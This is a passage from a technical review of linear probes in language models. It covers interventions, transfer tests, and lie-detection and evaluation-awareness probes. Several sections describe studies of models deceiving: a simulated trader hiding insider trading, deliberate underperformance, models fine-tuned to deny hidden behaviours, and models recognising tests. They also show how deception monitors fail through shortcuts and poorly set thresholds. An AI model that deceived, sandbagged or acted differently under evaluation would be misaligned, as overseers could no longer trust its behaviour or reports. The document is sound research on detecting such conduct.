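Patching also replaces everything in a token, including information unrelated to the count. It can identify where important information is, but not whether the probe's direction carries it. A narrower version replaces only the component along v:

$$h' = h^{\text{target}} + \big((h^{\text{source}} - h^{\text{target}})\cdot v\big)\,v$$

### Features behind a truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues asked which parts of a probe's direction affect behaviour. They studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model, with prompts that told it to answer incorrectly whether factual statements were true. A probe direction at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 features. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, the probe's score w · h is approximately

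$$w\cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$$

They ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, |w · dᵢ|, and separately by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings, and 22 were in the top 200 of both. This overlap is well above chance, which would give 2.4 features for the top 200, but the rankings mostly differed.

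The researchers then removed different sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's score.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
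| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed about a third as many answers as removing those that contributed most to its score. The formula explains the difference, since a feature can point almost exactly along w and still contribute nothing because it is rarely active. The method used to choose the top contributors also takes the features' strengths into account, and only three of those features were also in the most aligned set. Removing the features with the largest gradients changed no more answers than removing the aligned ones, which shows that a gradient can be a poor predictor of the effect of removal.

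The title *Decodability is Not Causality* suggests a broader conclusion than these results support. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the probe had found a direction that the model uses. But the geometry of the probe's weights alone did not identify the important features.

The random control is weak here because most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given input, so removing 16 at random may remove almost nothing. The most aligned features are a better comparison for the set that was high in both rankings. Removing the most aligned features removed 13.9% of the activations' length, compared with 5.7% for the set high in both, but changed half as many answers. The size of the edit therefore can't explain why the set high in both rankings had more effect.

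In a run on 800 statements, the model initially answered "True" for 710. Removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". If removal had just made the model unable to tell true from false, more answers might have changed from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues explain that the edit removed evidence for "True", which pushed all answers towards "False". Setting each feature to its average strength instead of zero would keep the overall balance and show how much the model relied on differences between statements.

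### Features behind the probe and behind the text

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced the computations that led to a probe's score and to the logit of the next token. The study used transcoders, which replace part of each transformer layer with sparse features, to build an attribution graph for each of these two numbers. Each graph shows which features contributed to the number and through which connections. Palit and colleagues describe the features in the two graphs as largely non-overlapping, and they tested the difference by removing either the features that appeared in only one graph or those that appeared in both.

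These are the results for two concepts in Gemma-2-2B, where the unedited probe scores were 102.5 for toxicity and 41.9 for truthfulness:

| Features removed | Toxicity: change in score | Toxicity: next token changed | Truthfulness: change in score | Truthfulness: next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the probe's graph | −61.2 | 0% | −12.0 | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | −0.7 | 100% | 0.0 | 100% |
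| In both graphs | −66.0 | 38% | −38.9 | 67% |

The model could lose most of the toxicity probe's signal without changing its next word. This makes sense for prompts such as a report that quotes an insult and then continues in neutral language, because the model can represent the insult and still predict a next word that doesn't depend on it. A different output, such as the answer to "is this message offensive?", might depend on the same features. A claim that a network does not use a concept therefore has to specify which output it covers.

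"Largely non-overlapping" overstates the separation. Removing the features that appear in both graphs had the largest effect on both probe scores, and it lowered the truthfulness score three times as much as removing the probe-only features did. Part of the separation also comes from how Palit and colleagues chose the features. They selected one set because it contributed to the probe's score but not appreciably to the token, and the other for the reverse, so the removals mainly confirm that the graphs identified the right contributions. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features for truthfulness changed neither the score nor the token, so the method did not separate the two in that model.

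### Objections to interventions

Removal may leave some of the concept behind, perhaps in a non-linear form or at another token. If the output stays the same, the network may be using what remains. A researcher can check whether any of the concept remains by training new linear and non-linear probes after the removal, at the edited layer and at later ones. If any of these probes still detects the concept, the network has kept it or computed it again, and an unchanged output is weak evidence about whether the network uses it.

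Finding no effect from removing one direction is weak evidence that a network ignores a concept, partly because the researcher may have removed the wrong direction. In Chameleon-30B, Zhang and colleagues first estimated the text-minus-image direction from the model's embedding table or from artificial sequences of image tokens. Removing it had no selective effect in any of 19 settings. When they estimated it again from real images passed through the model's own image tokeniser, removing it in the middle layers hurt navigation by 33.2 points more than it hurt the Boolean task.

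An intervention can also damage other concepts. Canby and colleagues argued in 2025 that an intervention should be complete, removing all of the target property, and selective, leaving unrelated properties alone. These aims conflict when concepts share directions. In BAGEL, a model with separate pathways for understanding and generating images, a probe on one direction in the understanding pathway was 73% accurate. Removing that direction did not hurt spatial tasks more than control tasks. Removing 16 directions from the same pathway lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and 32.3 points on control tasks. These edits did not isolate the spatial information, so they can't show whether the model uses it.

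A control task is useful only if damage to the model's other abilities would lower its score on that task. Removing BAGEL's generation-pathway direction hurt spatial tasks more than it hurt the original control tasks, but it also lowered accuracy by 53.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fitting probes for other concepts before the edit and testing them afterward is a more direct way to check what else the edit changed.

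Some of the damage may come from removing a constant. Between 47% and 58% of the squared length of BAGEL's activations lay along the generation-pathway direction in the affected layers, but most of this was the same for every input. After Zhang and colleagues subtracted the mean, the share fell to between 0.4% and 3.2%. Later layers may need that constant even if they ignore the differences between inputs. With h̄ as the mean activation, a safer removal is

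$$h' = h - \big((h-\bar h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

which sets the projection to its average instead of zero.

Finally, editing may give the network activations it never normally produces, so its behaviour may reveal little about how it works on real inputs. Researchers can limit this problem by keeping the projection within the range seen in the data, reporting the effect at several strengths, and measuring how far the final representation moves from real ones, as in the gorilla study. Copying the projection from a real example, as in the narrower form of patching, guarantees a realistic value along v but not a realistic combination of components. For example, a photograph of an empty road may receive the "car" component without those for wheels and windows. With matched pairs, researchers can copy only the component along v, then copy the whole difference between the two activations, and compare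 the effects. The share of the full effect that v alone reproduces is a good measure of how much of the concept's influence the probe has found.

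## Testing whether the probe holds on new data

Researchers usually test a probe on examples held back from its own dataset. These share the wording, topics and labelling habits of the training examples, so accuracy on them overstates how well the probe detects the intended concept. For example, one dataset often used for truth probes has 1,496 statements that all follow the pattern "The city of Bhopal is in India." A probe could do well on held-out cities by detecting that a city and a country often appear together in text, but it would then also label "The city of Bhopal is not in India" as true. Similarly, if an annotator counted every evasive answer as a lie, a probe that learned to do the same would be marked correct on the held-out examples too.

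### How to test transfer

In a transfer test, the researcher trains the probe on one dataset, fixes its layer, weights and cut-off, then tests it on other datasets. The results are easiest to interpret if each test set changes one thing, such as replacing cities with chemical elements, a single sentence with a conversation, or "is in" with "is not in". Each test set needs its own score, because three AUROCs of 0.95 and one of 0.35 give a respectable average of 0.80 even though the probe ranks the fourth dataset backwards.

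AUROC only measures ranking, so the researcher should also report error rates at the fixed cut-off, because the cut-off may fail to transfer even when the ranking does. Training a second probe on each test dataset also helps. If the second probe succeeds where the first fails, the layer contains information that predicts the labels, but the first probe's direction does not capture it.

### Precision when the concept is rare

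Many studies report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of positives the probe flags) and specificity (the share of negatives it does not flag). Suppose a lie probe scores 95% on both, and 1 in 1,000 of a model's replies is a lie. In 100,000 replies, the probe flags 95 of the 100 lies and 5% of the 99,900 honest replies, which is 4,995. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged replies are lies, a precision of about 2%.

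In general, if the concept has frequency q and the probe has sensitivity s and false positive rate f,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{qs}{qs + (1-q)f}$$

| Frequency of lies | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1.9% |

For rare concepts, false positives matter far more than misses. If 1 in 1,000 replies is a lie, perfect sensitivity would raise precision only to 2.0%, while cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. Even if the probe flags no honest replies, a researcher needs to test about 3,000 of them to bring the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for that rate down to 0.1%. Those replies should come from ordinary use of the model, because the probe may flag the honest replies in a lie dataset at a different rate.

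### Truth directions and negation

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that it failed on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark found that linear probes trained only on affirmative statements also failed on negated ones, but probes trained on both kinds transferred to new topics.

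Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activations for a statement on topic i as

$$h \approx \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where μᵢ is the topic's mean activation. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while t_P reverses under negation. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements has the direction t_G + t_P. The product τp is the exclusive-or of "true" and "negated", so on negated statements this probe fails in the same way as the earlier example with a readable exclusive-or, and it ranks them backwards if t_P is longer than t_G. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P.

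Bürger and colleagues also tested probes on lies that LLaMA3-8B told in role-play, such as an estate agent hiding termites from a buyer. On new topics, logistic regression was 94.6% accurate and a difference-of-means probe 92.2%. On the role-play replies, logistic regression fell to 79%, while the difference of means reached 90.5%. A method built on t_G, with an adjustment for negation, reached 93.9% on new topics and 93.8% on role-play. Accuracy on new topics therefore did not predict which probe would be accurate on a new format. The role-play test was easier than real monitoring because it used only the 104 of 208 replies that one researcher judged to be clear lies or clearly truthful.

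The two directions don't capture everything that predicts truth. After Bürger and colleagues removed both, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and that instructions in the prompt change how well probes generalise.

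### Linear probes for strategic deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on factual statements that came after instructions to be honest or deceptive. They tested the probes in scenarios where a model deceives without being told to, such as one with a simulated trader who hides insider trading. They reported that the probes detected at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false positive rate of 1%.

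Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, traced part of this result to the cut-off. The released code set it at the 99th percentile of individual token scores in ordinary replies, although the probe judges a reply by its average score. When Cooney and colleagues set the cut-off so that 1% of whole replies exceeded it, sensitivity fell to 73.2%. If the behaviour the probe is meant to detect occurs in 1 in 1,000 replies, a false positive rate of 1% limits precision to about 9%, even with perfect sensitivity.

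Cooney and colleagues then compared lies induced by a prompt with lies learned through fine-tuning. The prompted lies were wrong answers to trivia questions that the model otherwise answered correctly. For the trained lies, they fine-tuned 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One model chose feminine word forms when translating a user's text into French, but claimed to know nothing about the user's gender. The table gives median scores for two linear or nearly linear probes and for a classifier that uses only the model's yes-or-no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions.

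| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted | Balanced accuracy: trained | AUROC: prompted | AUROC: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction probe's balanced accuracy on trained lies was close to chance, but its AUROC was 0.75. Its direction therefore still partly separated the two classes, and much of the drop in accuracy came from a threshold that no longer suited the data.

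To find the cause of the remaining loss, Cooney and colleagues induced the gender secret with a prompt instead of fine-tuning. The instruction probe did poorly on this type of lie even without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its losses.

Some labels may also be wrong, because a model that has only learned to recite a denial is not lying. Cooney and colleagues looked for evidence of the hidden belief in the models' written reasoning and in new situations. Their gender models acted on the intended belief in 60% of new cases for one base model and 78% for the other. The belief was weaker still in an older model trained to treat users as female, which assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

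Tests on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models, show a similar problem. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a probe trained on the benchmark detected lies about hazardous knowledge, but neither a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions nor a follow-up probe did. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors tend to fail when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie.

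### Finding the shortcut behind a lie probe

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) shows which shortcuts some of these probes learn. The team collected 8,916 replies from three language models, which gave half of them as an ordinary assistant and half as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They counted a reply as false if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

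In the first version of the test, every false reply followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. In the second version, both replies followed the same character prompt. A separate compliance test set truth against obedience. For example, the model had to put the answer to "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)" with "[11]". These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B:

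| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same kind of facts, plus instructed wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

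An AUROC of 0.032 is more informative than one of 0.5, which is chance level. It means the probe gave the obedient wrong answer a higher truth score in about 97% of pairs, so its scores tracked obedience or something close to it.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row with added questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer, so that truth and obedience differ in the training data. This largely explains its perfect compliance score. The same-prompt score is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters. But with a different model, Gemma 4, one of the other probes came close to perfect on all three of the paper's shortcut tests and scored only 0.171 on the same-prompt test, so there must be shortcuts that the three tests do not cover.

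Format alone also had a large effect. A probe trained on simple facts without a chat format scored 0.628 in the different-prompts test. Putting the same facts into a chat and reading the activations at the end of the model's turn raised the score to 0.899.

### Probes for whether a model recognises a test

If language models can tell a safety test from ordinary use, they may behave differently in the test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for this distinction in Llama 3.3 70B. For each of six training sets, they built a difference-of-means probe at each of 80 layers and kept the one from the best layer. These six probes had AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829 on a benchmark of test and deployment prompts.

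The probe that Nguyen and colleagues chose for further work had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. It classed 100% of the prompts in an insider-trading test as test-like, 94% in a test of deliberate underperformance, 81% in a role-playing test and 37% in a fourth deception test. The controls rule out only two simple shortcuts, prompt length and special characters, which is not enough to support the researchers' conclusion that the probe detects meaningful features rather than spurious correlations. They also used the same benchmark to choose the layers and cut-off and to calculate the AUROCs, and the probe gave test-like scores to ordinary users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems.

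Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the format explanation directly on Llama 3.1 8B. She combined two contexts, test and deployment, with two formats, structured and free-form. One probe learned from the usual contrast of benchmark questions with casual user prompts, and another learned from all four combinations. The table gives the share of prompts that each classed as tests:

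| Prompts | Usual training | All four combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Rewriting user prompts in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on the usual probe's output, so the probe was detecting benchmark layout rather than formal language. Testing it only on benchmark questions and casual prompts could not have shown this, because layout always matched context in that data.

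The second probe's success is less conclusive. Devbunova tested it on a random split of the same four sets, and all the user prompts, rewritten or not, came from one source, so the probe could have learned to recognise that source. The conversational "tests" were opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, and these lines may look like ordinary conversation when read alone. Both probes also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as deployment.

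Matched pairs control only for the features they match. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs that share a task, style and length and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test. Some of the test versions explicitly mention a benchmark or test, so the probe may be detecting those words. Running the probe on test versions without those words would show whether it detects anything else.

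### Transfer as the choice of a subspace

The activations may contain a direction that transfers to new data even if ordinary training does not find it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for such directions in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on 231 role-playing replies and tested them on three other datasets. In the first, a simulated trader reports on a trade. In the second, the trader answers a direct question about insider information. In the third, the model deliberately underperforms on some tasks.

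They first found the 100 principal components along which the training activations varied most. If the columns of U are a chosen subset of these components, the probe's score is

$$v\cdot(U^\top h)+b = (Uv)\cdot h+b$$

so it is still a linear probe, but its direction Uv has to lie in the subspace spanned by those components. Choosing the subset is therefore a strict form of regularisation, which can exclude a shortcut however well it predicts the training labels.

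Yoo and Skapars first chose components by a greedy search. At each step, they added the component that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the test dataset, but they fitted the weights only on role-playing replies. They measured the result on other examples from the test dataset. This search shows what is possible, but it can't be used on a new dataset that has no labels. Their second method needs no labels from the test dataset. A language model described each component from the replies that scored highest and lowest on it, then rated how likely the component was to transfer. They kept the 19 components that got the highest rating in two runs.

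| Probe | Trader's report | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The greedy search needed only about 15 components for either dataset. Choosing components by their descriptions closed 78% of the gap between the full probe and the greedy probe for the trader's report, but only 25% for underperformance. On the trader's direct answers, the full probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

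Components with large weights in the original probe transferred no better than the full activations, possibly because they captured the wording of the answers in the original dataset. Judging by the descriptions, one of them mostly separated an explicit "No" from an admission, while a component that helped on both datasets in the table separated denying or deflecting from giving details. But the greedy search also chose a component about medical leave and project status for both datasets, and the language model rated it poorly. Either the rating missed something useful or the component helped by chance. Comparing the 19 components with many random sets of 19 would show how much of the gain comes from choosing components by their descriptions rather than from using fewer components.

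### A spurious direction or several directions

If a probe fails to transfer because its direction is spurious, its AUROC should fall well below 0.5 on a dataset where the suspected shortcut predicts the wrong label. Removing the correlation between the shortcut and the concept from the training data should also improve transfer to datasets that the researcher did not design around that shortcut. The compliance results at least partly meet both conditions.

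Alternatively, the network may represent several properties that people call by one name. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The probes transferred well across these kinds but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each.

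Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist. Their joint probe is weaker evidence for a general direction than it looks, because its test examples came from the datasets it was trained on. A better test of transfer would leave each kind of lie out of training in turn and test the probe on it. The evidence for specific directions is also inconclusive. After they removed the shared directions, each probe still worked on the dataset it was trained on and fell to near chance on others, but a shortcut specific to each dataset would produce the same pattern. Two independently built datasets of sycophantic lies could help distinguish these explanations. If a direction transfers between them but not to factual statements, the network probably represents sycophantic lying separately. If it doesn't transfer between them, a shortcut is more likely. Removing the direction,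 as in the truth-probe experiment in the previous section, would then show whether the network uses it.

Comparing the probes' directions adds less than it might seem to. Ying and colleagues measured the similarity of two probes as

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This explained 98% of the variance in transfer scores, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. But the formula is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Since the probe trained on the test dataset is almost perfect there, any probe whose scores correlate with its scores must also do well. The measure is a better way to compare directions, but it can't predict transfer to a dataset without labels.

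### Labels that people apply unevenly

A probe can also appear to fail because the two datasets define the concept differently. Von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther character's claims as lies because the ordinary assistant would contradict them. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite when it makes the statement, and they note that role-play may change what the model believes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie only if the model had instructions to deceive, which excludes spontaneous lies.

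In one of Ying and colleagues' datasets, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the labels count true statements as lies because they break the user's expectation. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth datasets. Reversing the labels raises the score to about 0.72, so the probe had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

Researchers can test for inconsistent labels by relabeling the transfer set under each definition of the concept and rescoring the probe without refitting it. If one definition raises the score sharply, the probe probably tracks that version of the concept. It also helps to have several people label the same examples independently. If the probe's errors are mainly on examples where the labelers disagree, the labels are at least part of the problem. If it fails just as often where they all agree, the cause is more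 likely to be a spurious or separate direction.

Removing ambiguous cases hides this problem. Yoo and Skapars left out 766 of the 1,995 replies (38%) in the four datasets they used because a language model had marked them as ambiguous. A monitor in real use would have to score such replies too.
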